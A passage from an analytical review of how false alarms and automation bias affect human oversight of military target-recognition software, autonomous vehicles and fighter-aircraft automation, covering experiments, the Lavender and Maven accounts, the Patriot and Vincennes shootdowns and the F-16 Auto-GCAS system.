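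These results could explain why some experiments find false alarms worse than misses and others do not, but they need a larger test. If the groups were about equal in size, only roughly six students fell into each combination of aid and attention rating. The attention ratings came from a questionnaire, not from a measure of how well people switched between tasks. Students with high and low ratings also reported similar trust in the aid, even though they used it very differently.

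### Trained crews and rare targets

Most of these experiments used students, who know little about the targets and lose only points or a small bonus if they are wrong. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 active-duty military personnel formally trained to find threats on the seabed. The participants searched sonar data from practice missions for artificial targets. Each search took well over an hour on average and contained only five objects of the main target type. An aid circled possible targets, with errors set to resemble those of systems in service.

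When rested, the operators found 79% of the main targets both with and without the aid. They accepted about 27% of the aid's false marks and, despite their training, rejected about 22% of its correct ones. Because each search had so few targets, one rejected mark changes an operator's percentage a great deal.

It is unclear how much of this was a cry-wolf effect. Smith and colleagues kept the aid's probabilities of detection and false alarm secret and used the same settings throughout, so they did not compare many false alarms with few. An operator might reject a correct mark because earlier marks were false, or because the object does not look like a mine. Separating these causes would require giving similar crews the same targets with different numbers of false marks.

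The operators stayed awake for about 24 hours and used the aid in three of their four searches. Their trust in it fell over that time, but their compliance did not clearly fall. They still found about 80% of the main targets and rejected roughly as many correct marks as before. Fatigue, the growing number of false alarms they had seen, or both may have lowered their trust. These effects can't be separated because every operator became more tired and more experienced with the aid at the same time.

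Real missions are harder in ways that could make operators more or less likely to check an alarm. A whole search area may contain no mines, which gives operators more reason to expect that the next alarm is false. But missing a mine could kill people, which gives them more reason to check anyway. In the experiment by Wiczorek and colleagues, students lost ten points for either a miss or a false alarm, so they had no such reason to favour checking.

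### How many false alarms are too many?

In *User acceptance of intelligent avionics*, an early study of target recognition for aircraft, people used a simulated aid and rated its tactical value at different levels of performance. They saw obvious value only if the aid detected at least 70% of targets and raised no more than 0.167 false alarms per square degree of the view. How useful an aid is at that false-alarm limit depends on how many targets are in view. In a view 12 degrees wide and 10 degrees high, the limit allows about 20 false alarms. If the aid found every target, its PPV would be about 9% with two targets in view and 50% with 20.

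The ratings also measure users' opinions rather than their performance. Monfort and colleagues found that false icons hurt people's performance more than missing icons did, but people's trust barely reflected the difference. An aid that users rate as valuable could therefore still make them worse at the task.

Another proposed limit is based on overall reliability. Chen and Terrence cite a review by Wickens and Dixon, which concluded that an aid that is right less than about 70% of the time is worse than none. The results from Dixon and colleagues only partly fit this. Both of their imperfect aids were right 60% of the time, but only the one with false alarms made students significantly worse at detecting failures than having no aid. An aid above the limit may not help either. The mine-detection aid was right 83% of the time but gave practised people no benefit. When targets are rare, an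 aid can be far above the limit and still produce mostly false alarms, as Cazares's cargo scanner does.

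## Why do operators sometimes accept false alarms as real?

Automation bias can lead operators to accept a false alarm despite evidence against it, although many false alarms can make them doubt the next one. Accepting a false alarm is an error of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a farm truck that the software has labelled a rocket launcher. The other form of this bias is an error of omission, in which a person overlooks a real threat because the system did not flag it.

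Operators also approve false alarms for reasons other than bias. An analyst who has ten seconds and only the software's picture may not have enough evidence to tell a truck from a launcher. A commander may also order staff to approve every alarm above a certain score, which leaves them no authority to refuse. Training can't help in either case, though it may help operators who overlook evidence they have.

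### Why people stop checking

People have good reason to check a system less when it is usually right. In *Patriot Wars*, the engineering psychologist Hawley (2017) draws on 35 years of work with the US Army's Patriot air defence system to explain that long periods of successful operation make crews complacent, so they skip checks they ought to make. Boredom adds to the problem. A general asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

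Lack of time and a heavy workload make it harder to check an alarm. However, *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) notes that time limits, workload and stress can reduce automation bias as well as increase it. A crew under stress may rely on its own judgement instead of the machine's.

An organisation can also make it normal to defer to software. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita give the example of the UK Post Office, whose faulty accounting software led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people who ran local branches. Managers preferred to believe that hundreds of these people were thieves rather than that the software was wrong.

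### When a more accurate system is harder to correct

Higher accuracy can make the remaining errors harder to catch. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted in a later study of military cadets, found that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

Suppose a system raises 1,000 alarms and each takes a minute to check. If half the alarms are false and reviewers catch 90% of those, they accept 50 false alarms as real. The table shows what share of false alarms reviewers must catch to accept no more than 50 as the system's PPV rises.

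| PPV | False alarms among 1,000 alarms | Average checking time per false alarm | Share reviewers must catch to let through at most 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 500 | 2 minutes | 90% |
| 0.90 | 100 | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 0.95 | 50 | 20 minutes | 0% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 100 minutes | 0% |

At a PPV of 0.90, 100 of every 1,000 alarms are false. Reviewers who have grown used to correct alarms and catch only 30% of the false ones will approve the other 70, so the better system leads to more wrong approvals than the worse one. At a PPV of 0.99, they could approve all 1,000 alarms and make only ten errors. The risk is greatest when a system is reliable enough that people stop checking its alarms but still makes too many errors to go unchecked. Hawley calls this the "dangerous middle ground" of automation.

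As software improves, reviewers see fewer false alarms, but those that remain may also be harder to recognise. The software stops labelling clouds as vehicles before it stops labelling civilian trucks as the military version of the same model.

### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) tested whether future officers are prone to automation bias. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point decided whether drawings of aircraft showed friendly or enemy planes. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 civilians from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. The civilians were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

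Participants learned to distinguish the planes by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten more planes, with 10 or 7 seconds for each. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from what they were told was an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

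The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the plane to check the advice.

| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Predicted rate when the AI was wrong, adjusted for differences between people | 8.3% | 18.2% |
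| Did not switch after correct AI advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |

The first pair of error rates, 3.9% and 9.0%, understates the risk because the AI's advice was correct in about half of those trials and so could not mislead anyone. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about one time in 12 and civilians nearly one time in five. The 95% confidence intervals for these adjusted rates do not overlap (4.4% to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for civilians).

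It is much less clear that military training caused the difference. The civilians scored 52% in practice, and guessing between the two possible answers would give 50%, which suggests that many had not learned the task or were not trying. Someone who is guessing has no grounds to reject advice. The adjusted figures account for practice scores, age, sex, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI, none of which clearly predicted errors. But skill at the task may affect errors in two opposing ways. People who know the planes have more reason to keep a correct answer, but they also start with more correct answers that bad advice could change.

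The three-year gap between the surveys matters too, because ChatGPT and similar tools became widespread in that time. Kahn and colleagues argue that the gap does not invalidate the comparison, since the task requires no knowledge of technology. Even so, a fair test of training would randomly assign similar cadets to take a course or not, then test both groups at the same time.

Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the instructions described the adviser as extensively tested, while the description made almost no difference to civilians. Paying attention to a system's test record is sensible if the record is true, but it did not help in this experiment because the adviser described as extensively tested was no more accurate than the other.

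The study also reports that both groups showed algorithm aversion (rejecting correct AI advice) in about 45% of trials. This figure is probably far too high. Kahn and colleagues say they selected trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer, but their totals of 516 and 1,592 match the number of all easy trials with AI advice. (For the cadets, 236 people × 5 rounds × 4/9 is about 524.) If they used all of those trials, anyone who had already given the right answer and kept it when the AI agreed would count as averse to algorithms.

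The AI gave correct advice in about 258 of the cadets' 516 trials. If cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 200 of these, so they could have rejected correct advice in only about 60 trials, not 229. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 380 for the civilians, not 718. The study therefore doesn't establish that the groups were equally averse to algorithms, or that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice.

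### Lavender in Gaza

The most disputed wartime case is Lavender, software that the Israeli military reportedly used to identify suspected militants in Gaza. *‘Lavender’* (2024), Yuval Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said the software gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be militants. It learned from data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at its peak it marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants.

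According to these officers, about two weeks into the war staff checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had marked and found that 90% were affiliated with Hamas. Because this check showed that the software was usually right, the army let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, enough to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.

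If 10% of 37,000 people were wrongly marked, the system made 3,700 errors, or about one for every 600 of the other residents in a population of 2.3 million. Checking that the target was male could remove women from the list but could not identify wrongly marked men. The officers said these men included police, civil defence workers, relatives of militants and people who had been given a militant's old phone.

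The 90% figure may also have been too high for much of the list. One officer said that on days with too few targets, the army lowered the score needed for an attack. Checking a sample at one threshold could not establish the accuracy of names added at a lower one. Another source said the training data included employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry whom the source did not consider militants. If the people who checked the sample used the same loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correctly identified militants.

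The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, it described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that the military does not appear to deny using digital tools to produce targets on a large scale. Officers could also still fail to make the checks that the directives require.

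A December 2024 Washington Post investigation, based on documents and interviews with more than a dozen people, supports parts of both accounts. Three people familiar with the systems said Lavender did score people on how likely they were to be militants, contradicting the military's denial. But vetting a target recommended by Lavender or a related system took between three minutes and five hours, not always 20 seconds.

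The Post also reported that the military had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without confirming the prediction. Another person said that sometimes the only check was whether the target was male. The Post's sources describe practices that varied and were sometimes as lax as +972 reported, so Kahn and colleagues go too far when they cite the Post to call the early reports of seconds-long reviews "likely incorrect".

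RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* concludes that outsiders can't fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The published accounts don't give the number of wrongly marked people the military attacked.

Staffing helps explain why reviews became short. The Post reported that about 300 soldiers worked around the clock in the targeting centre early in the war. If all of them had only reviewed names, getting through 37,000 would have taken each soldier more than 600 hours at five hours per name, compared with about six hours at three minutes per name.

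If the officers' account is right, much of what happened resulted from policy rather than automation bias. They knew the estimated error rate. One said it was acceptable because junior militants were not worth an analyst's time, and another trusted the statistics more than the judgment of a soldier who had just lost a friend. Teaching analysts about automation bias would do little to change their commanders' decision to accept that one in ten people marked as militants was not one.

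Some commanders may not have known which findings came from AI. According to the Post, intelligence reports to senior leaders did not show whether a finding came from an algorithm or a person, so a leader who wanted to check AI findings more carefully couldn't tell which ones they were.

### "Accept. Accept. Accept."

A US officer who used Maven told Katrina Manson about a similar habit of agreeing with the software's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." Kraus quotes the phrase from Manson's book. GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026) adds that the officer, an Army artillery targeter, was sceptical at first and could see little about why the software had flagged each target.

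The account doesn't include how many of the detections were false or what checks followed each click, so it doesn't show that the officer was wrong to accept them. The officer's trust may have grown because the software had improved since its first deployments.

But the volume of work makes careful review difficult. Manson said Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before the military added language models, and 5,000 afterwards. Kahn and colleagues report that 20 people in the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. If 20 people split 5,000 targets equally and each worked a 12-hour shift without breaks, they would have just under three minutes per target.

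Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) compares such approvals with a medical machine that often stopped and displayed an unclear error message with a prompt to press P to proceed. Staff got used to pressing it dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator pressed it several times during a real malfunction and gave a patient repeated overdoses. Those operators dismissed warnings while the Maven officer accepted them, but in both cases a person can press the button out of habit rather than judgement.

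### Patriot in 2003

Crews whose organisation teaches them to trust a system can shoot down friendly aircraft, as happened twice with the Patriot missile system in the 2003 Iraq war. Patriot classified aircraft and missiles by fixed rules, not machine learning. In the first case, it misclassified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the crew fired in self-defence, as the rules of engagement allowed. In the second, on 2 April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18. The two shootdowns killed three airmen.

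Hawley reports that the Army had told Patriot crews to trust the system without question. Training was largely "rote drills", and crews passed by carrying out the steps correctly rather than by questioning what the screen showed. Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War had strengthened this trust. The general in charge of Army air defence later worried about crews' "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*.

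The F/A-18 case is less simple than a crew accepting a false alarm. After the Tornado's loss, commanders put the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before Patriot fired. But when Patriot reported a ballistic missile, the officer who ordered the launchers to be made ready meant only to prepare, and either did not know or did not remember that in automatic mode the order would make Patriot fire. By Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track and there was no missile at all. The Patriot interceptor searched for one with its own seeker and found the jet. (Another account says that Patriot mistook the jet itself for a missile.)

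Researchers disagree about how far better crews could have prevented these deaths. In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding argues that the main problem was a disconnect between the Army's users and the contractors who developed the software, which a better Army culture would not have fixed. Hawley puts more weight on trust and training but also faults the design. Engineers had adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there is far less to mistake for a target. The mode gave Patriot crews few chances to intervene. The two explanations are compatible, because better software would have raised fewer false alarms and better-trained crews might have caught more of them.

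### USS Vincennes in 1988

The US Navy used a similar system, Aegis, but taught its crews to rely more on their own judgement. This did not prevent a worse disaster on 3 July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a military aircraft descending towards them.

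The ship was fighting Iranian vessels at the time, and intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, USS Stark, the year before. The crew therefore had reason to expect an attack, and a climbing airliner did not fit that expectation.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita treat the Vincennes case as algorithm aversion because the crew rejected correct output, but they also write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Misreading a screen under stress is different from distrusting it. Ding includes the Vincennes among accidents in which software development choices played a central part. If the display made the aircraft's altitude hard to follow, for example, telling crews to trust Aegis more would not have helped.

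Crews need to know when their system tends to be right. An order to always follow it might have saved Flight 655, but the Patriot crews who shot down the Tornado were following their system.

### What training and review time can change

After 2003, the Army added more oversight of decisions to fire, began training crews on incidents like the two shootdowns, and taught them to question Patriot's classifications. Hawley thinks the most important change was the Army accepting that the system can be wrong, but he reports that similar mistakes still happened in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. Training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. Hawley gives no error rates from before and after the changes, so his observations don't show how much they helped.

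Experience alone does not reliably keep people from trusting automation too much. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* describes a study in which less experienced radiologists seemed more likely to follow an AI's reading of a mammogram. But another study found that experienced pilots were more prone to errors of omission than inexperienced ones. Years of work with a reliable system may teach people to expect it to warn them.

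Hawley recommends giving crews many hard cases in which the system may be wrong, so that they learn when to doubt it. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, also call for training on a system's limits. They want armed forces to introduce AI gradually and to monitor the operators as well as the software. They base these recommendations on car and airliner accidents, not on tests of the measures with soldiers. Armed forces could monitor operators by inserting known false alarms into their work and counting how many they accept.

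More review time helps only if reviewers can use it to find new evidence. Suppose a Lavender analyst consults a second source that confirms 90% of real militants but 10% of wrongly marked people. If the source's errors are independent of the software's, the number of wrongly marked people falls from 3,700 to 370, and PPV rises from 90% to about 99%. But if the second source repeats the software's error for half of the 3,700, perhaps because both depend on the same phone records, and confirms 10% of the rest, about 2,000 remain. An analyst could study those records for five hours and still approve an attack on a man because he uses a phone his brother gave him.

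## How do false alarms affect trust in autonomous vehicles and aircraft?

When a machine controls its own movement, it can act on a false alarm before anyone has accepted or rejected it. A truck brakes for an obstacle that isn't there, a car asks its driver to take over for no reason, or a jet pulls up when it is in no danger of hitting the ground. In most of the driving experiments below, false alarms reduced trust less than misses did. But F-16 test pilots' trust in a system that takes over the controls to prevent a crash depended above all on whether it avoided false alarms.

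### Braking for tall grass

Many autonomous vehicles use cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Software combines the data to identify which ground ahead is safe. If it detects an obstacle, the vehicle brakes, steers around it or hands control to a person. *Is Too Much System Caution Counterproductive?* (2020) describes how designers of automatic emergency braking must trade false alarms against misses. Designers of target recognition systems face the same trade-off. When a false alarm makes a vehicle brake, the vehicle behind may run into it, and a convoy that has stopped is easier to attack.

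Driving off-road makes both errors harder to avoid. On a paved road, almost anything that sticks up from the surface is worth stopping for. In a field, the vehicle must also determine whether it can drive through what it detects. Lidar picks up tall grass much as it picks up a wall, so a vehicle that treats every reflection as solid will stop at the edge of a meadow. Dust reflects laser light and can look like an object. A puddle can reflect the laser beam away from the sensor and leave a gap in the data, much as a hole does. In a camera image, a shadow can resemble a ditch. Engineers can train the software to ignore grass, but then the vehicle may hit a tree stump hidden in it.

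Real obstacles are also rare compared with harmless ground. Suppose a vehicle examines 1,000 patches of ground per kilometre on a ten-kilometre route with two real obstacles. With a Pfa of only 0.1%, it would stop for about ten harmless patches, so its PPV would be 17% even if it detected both obstacles. If each needless stop took a minute, the stops would add about ten minutes to a half-hour trip at 20 km/h.

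Browne, Harp and colleagues, in *Ready, Fire, Aim* (2025), cite reported frustration with the autonomy of the US Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle as evidence that such systems often fail to perceive even familiar surroundings. They do not separate false alarms from misses. Counting how often people intervened would not separate them either, because both kinds of error can lead to an intervention. A person might restart a vehicle that has stopped at tall grass, which is a false alarm, or brake before a ditch that the software overlooked, which is a miss. To tell the two apart, trial teams would need to record what was on the ground each time.

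### Needless takeover requests in the Michigan experiment

Researchers at the University of Michigan compared how false alarms and misses affect trust in a driving experiment funded partly by the US Army. *Error Type, Risk, Performance, and Trust* (Zhao, Azevedo-Sa and colleagues, 2019) describes the design, and *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust* (Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues, 2020) reports the results. Eighty people aged 18 to 51 operated a simulated vehicle that kept its lane, held its speed and could brake in an emergency. While it drove, they searched a screen for the letter Q among many Os.

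Out of 12 events, one group had four false alarms, another had four misses, a third had two of each and a control group had no errors. In a false alarm, the system announced "Stopped vehicle ahead. Take control now!" on an empty road. In a miss, it gave no warning of a stopped vehicle. Each group was meant to have 20 people, and everyone drove on both a straight road and a curvy one.

After each event, participants rated the change in their trust on a five-point scale, from a significant decrease to a significant increase. They also answered questions about trust after each drive. Final trust differed significantly between the groups and was lower after misses than after false alarms. Participants considered the curvy road riskier, and the more risk they perceived, the less they trusted the system.

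The scoring gave drivers reason to mind misses more than false alarms. They earned a point for each Q and lost five points whenever the emergency brakes came on, and their final score decided a bonus of up to $35. A driver who kept searching during a miss could lose five points, whereas a false alarm only took up the time needed to look at an empty road. The false alarms were also just spoken requests. Drivers might judge false alarms more harshly if the car braked suddenly and threw them forward.

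The published results don't include average trust scores, so they do not show how large the gap was. The overall test treats each person's two drives as independent, and the test comparing false alarms with misses appears to be one for paired data, although the two groups contained different people. Correcting the tests would weaken the evidence but probably not overturn it, because the overall difference between the groups would remain statistically significant even if each person's two scores were identical.

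Zhao and colleagues also claim in the abstract that risky roads strengthened the effects of errors, but the reported tests show only that people who perceived more risk trusted the system less. They had predicted that errors would have stronger effects on the straight road, because people would expect the automation to cope there. They had also planned to record how long drivers watched the road, which they considered the best behavioural sign of trust in their setup, but the 2020 results include only self-reports.

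In a later experiment by the same group (Azevedo-Sa, Zhao and colleagues, 2021, *How internal and external risks affect the relationships between trust and driver*), lower reliability reduced trust among 37 drivers, but lower visibility did not. Danger outside the vehicle therefore does not always reduce trust in the system driving it.

### Drivers' reactions after an error

Chen and Liu (2025), in *Impact of Road Event Recognition Reliability in Autonomous Vehicles on Driver Trust*, measured reaction times as well as trust. Sixty drivers aged 20 to 30 each completed six simulated drives of about 18 minutes, with 15 events per drive. The system was right in 93%, 80% or 60% of the events, so each drive had about one, three or six errors, either all false alarms or all misses. Half the drivers also searched for a Q among Os on a tablet.

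At the two lower levels of reliability, drivers trusted the system more when its errors were false alarms than when they were misses. They reacted to the next event about 0.14 seconds faster after a false alarm, a difference that could be due to chance, and 0.41 seconds more slowly after a miss. Their reactions showed no cry-wolf effect. However, several errors left drivers sceptical, and their trust never fully recovered even when later warnings were correct. One likely reason they still responded promptly is that a driver can check a takeover request by looking at the road.

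The slower reactions after a miss are harder to explain. If misses make people rely less on the absence of an alarm, drivers should have watched the road more closely and reacted faster. Chen and Liu suggest that misses left drivers less ready to take over, especially when they had another task.

Drivers who were busy with the tablet were especially slow to take over when the most reliable system, at 93% reliability, missed an obstacle. They took 6.1 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds after a correct warning. At 70 km/h, a car travels about 30 metres in the extra 1.6 seconds. Each drive at this reliability level had only one error, so the 6.1-second figure is based on few misses.

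Other studies differ on whether false alarms or misses harm trust more. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Chancey and others in which false alarms did more harm. In *A Case Study of Trust on Autonomous Driving* (2019), misses did more harm, and false alarms did not always reduce trust. Trust fell after 25% of false alarms and rose after 19%. The researchers counted any rise within ten seconds of the alarm, so some of these rises may have had other causes. Trust also tended to rise during uneventful stretches of driving.

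All these drivers often met real hazards. Even in *Building Trust Profiles in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2023), where four of one group's eight takeover requests were false, that group met one real hazard for every false alarm. The off-road route imagined above would have five needless stops for every real obstacle. Soldiers supervising such a vehicle might lose patience in a way that a short simulated drive cannot reproduce.

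### How the F-16 avoids needless pull-ups

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, takes control of an F-16 fighter that is about to hit the ground. It levels the wings, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have lost consciousness during a hard turn. Earlier systems only gave a warning, which an unconscious pilot could not act on, and they were prone to false alarms.

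Auto-GCAS repeatedly calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it began to pull up now and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. It waits as long as it safely can before pulling up. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) describes how the developers set the length of that wait. Pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended.

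From these flights, the developers derived a "nuisance budget", which is the time between when pilots stop considering an automatic pull-up premature and the last moment when the aircraft could still clear the ground by pulling up.

A simplified example shows how the budget works. Suppose an F-16 dives at 30 degrees towards flat ground at 200 metres per second, so that it loses 100 metres of height each second. After subtracting gravity, a 5 g pull-up bends its path upwards with an acceleration of about 40 metres per second squared:

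radius of the pull-up = speed² ÷ acceleration = 200² ÷ 40 = 1,000 metres

height lost = radius × (1 − cos 30°) = 134 metres

The aircraft must therefore start pulling up at least 134 metres above the ground. If the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds, pilots will accept a pull-up that begins anywhere between 284 and 134 metres. The system needs part of that range as a margin for errors in the map, the measured height and the predicted path.

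Acting at a fixed height would not work as well. At 300 metres per second, the same pull-up loses about 301 metres. A system that always acted at 310 metres would only just save the faster aircraft, but it would take over the slower one nearly 1.8 seconds before it had to, which is outside the budget. The Auto-GCAS team defined a nuisance by time instead of height above the ground, which earlier developers had used.

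The designers of Auto-GCAS ranked three rules in order of importance: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid collisions. This order makes sense because pilots can switch the system off. The designers aimed for a system that could have prevented up to 98% of past crashes of this kind. If 30% of the pilots who would otherwise crash had switched it off, it would prevent at most 69%. A system that acted later and could prevent only 90% would save more pilots if they all left it on.

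### What pilots thought of Auto-GCAS

Engineers had been working on the system since at least 1983. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of Air Force slides from 2017, describes "fierce resistance" from pilots. By 2017, the system had four confirmed saves. According to the slides, interviewing pilots, repeatedly redesigning the system and letting pilots see how it worked helped build trust.

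Lyons and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots from Edwards Air Force Base about a system that automatically pulls an aircraft up to keep it from hitting the ground. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. They also trusted it because it had worked reliably in tests and because its pull-up resembled the one they had learned in training. Two arrowheads on the display moved toward each other as the aircraft neared the point of activation, so pilots could anticipate what the system would do. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might use this cue to fly closer to the ground.

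These interviews show what pilots considered important, not how much each false alarm would reduce their trust. Test pilots also know far more about the system than most pilots do. But in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed operational F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study and found that they generally trusted the system to the right degree. They kept a healthy scepticism and tended to blame faults on hardware. They also said that an activation did not damage a pilot's reputation, which removes one reason to switch the system off.

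Auto-GCAS uses fixed rules rather than machine learning, so its success does not show that pilots would trust a machine-learning system. It is still informative because pilots risk their lives when they rely on it and can choose whether to leave it on, unlike people in a simulator. Its method of waiting before it acts also has limits for autonomous vehicles, because delay removes premature alarms more reliably than alarms about obstacles that do not exist. When Auto-GCAS acts too early, the ground is usually a real hazard, and waiting gives the pilot a chance to turn away. A vehicle that mistakes a shadow for a ditch may make the same mistake at 10 metres as at 50, so waiting may not prevent the false alarm.

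### Pilots under simulated missile attack

*Effect Of False Alarm Rate On Pilot Use And Trust Of Automation* (Cafarelli and Hansman, 1998) examined how false alarms affect pilots in danger. US Air Force F-16 pilots flew combat and non-combat missions in a realistic simulator with a sensor that warned of approaching missiles. The researchers tested the sensor at two levels of automation and three false alarm rates.

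As false alarms became more common, pilots trusted the sensor less, preferred the lower level of automation, and had more missiles hit their aircraft. They also reacted more slowly to the sensor's alerts, although this effect seemed to weaken at higher false-alarm rates. Unlike Chen and Liu's drivers, the pilots showed a cry-wolf effect, perhaps because they had no quick way to check whether a missile was approaching, as drivers do when they look at the road.

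The preference for less automation may have contributed to the extra hits, because the higher level protected the aircraft better in these scenarios. The slower reactions could also have caused them, as could false alarms that distracted pilots while a real missile approached. Separating these causes would require assigning pilots to a level of automation instead of letting them choose.

Even pilots who said they had little trust in the sensor preferred using some automation to switching it off. Cafarelli and Hansman attribute this to the balance of benefits and drawbacks and to the difficulty and danger of the task. Evading a missile without help is hard, so an unreliable warning may still be worth having. But the danger was simulated, and pilots in real danger might respond faster to a doubtful alert.

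### Trust in an AI that flies

In a dogfight, the automation controls the aircraft almost continuously, so a pilot cannot review each manoeuvre in advance. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, used its Air Combat Evolution programme to study whether pilots would trust AI in this role. In September 2023, an AI-controlled X-62A, a modified F-16, flew a simulated dogfight against an F-16 with a human pilot. People aboard the X-62A could take control if necessary, according to GZERO Media's *The military jet that acts alone* (2024).

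Scielzo and Lin (2025) report in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* that the programme assessed trust from how pilots used the AI's interface and where they looked. A pilot who trusts the AI should need to check on it less often. Observing this behaviour comes closer to measuring dependence than a questionnaire does, but a pilot may also stop checking because something else needs attention. The measures alone would not show whether false alarms or some other worry had lowered a pilot's trust.

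A dogfight is also a poor test of false alarms if the AI does not have to find its opponent. In DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020, an AI beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator. Browne and colleagues point out that the software received exact data on the opponent's position, speed and direction. In real combat, displays may show aircraft that do not exist or label friendly aircraft as enemies. A pilot could reasonably trust the AI to fly but doubt its ability to detect and identify other aircraft.

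Some pilots may distrust an AI before it makes any error on their flight. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* mentions DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits several years earlier. One pilot turned off the assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him. The description fits the Air Combat Evolution programme, which TWZ does not name. It is unclear from the article whether the pilot had seen the assistant raise false alarms before, or whether leaving it on would have been safe.

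### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force is testing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters and follow commands from the fighters' pilots. A pilot directing several of these jets has to judge them all at the same time.

Scielzo and Lin studied this with 14 people who had flown military aircraft and 14 novices. In an F-16 simulator, each participant directed four wingmen against enemy air defences. Each mission had five possible targets, some of them decoys, and the wingmen combined their sensor data into a confidence score for each target. A score above 80% was a recommendation to attack, so a decoy that scored above 80% was a false alarm. Participants could inspect each wingman's data, and later reports showed them whether their decisions had been right.

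On a scale from 1 to 5, trust averaged 3.82 in the missions where the recommendations were good throughout or at the start, and 2.37 where they were bad throughout or at the start. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchors trust for the rest of a mission, but that each new mission resets it.

The evidence for anchoring has several weaknesses. The mission that began badly had three bad recommendations out of five, while the one that began well had two. The mission that began badly also required participants to avoid hostile boats, which could have affected how they felt about the system. The order of errors in two missions differs between the design table and the text, though the trust ratings fit the text better. The analysis also does not separate false alarms from misses, so it cannot show which reduced trust more.

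People's trust ratings during a mission were not significantly related to how often they followed the recommendations, but their scores on a longer questionnaire after each mission were, with a correlation of 0.48. A cockpit display that adapts to a pilot's trust would therefore need a better measure than a quick rating during the mission to predict what the pilot will do.

An unreliable wingman does not necessarily lower pilots' trust in the others. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an Air Force Research Laboratory experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four simulated wingmen in each of six scenarios and chose one to strike a ground target. Four of the scenarios included an unreliable wingman. Its presence increased the pilots' workload but did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable wingmen.

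With only 13 pilots, the experiment could have missed a small loss of trust. Judging each wingman separately is sensible if one has a damaged sensor. But if all four run the same software and one mistakes a decoy for a radar, pilots would be right to trust all four less, because the others may well make the same mistake.

Flight tests have not yet answered these questions publicly. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* reports that in October 2026 an F-22 pilot gave broad instructions to a single YFQ-44A, and its software determined how to carry them out. The aircraft performed manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

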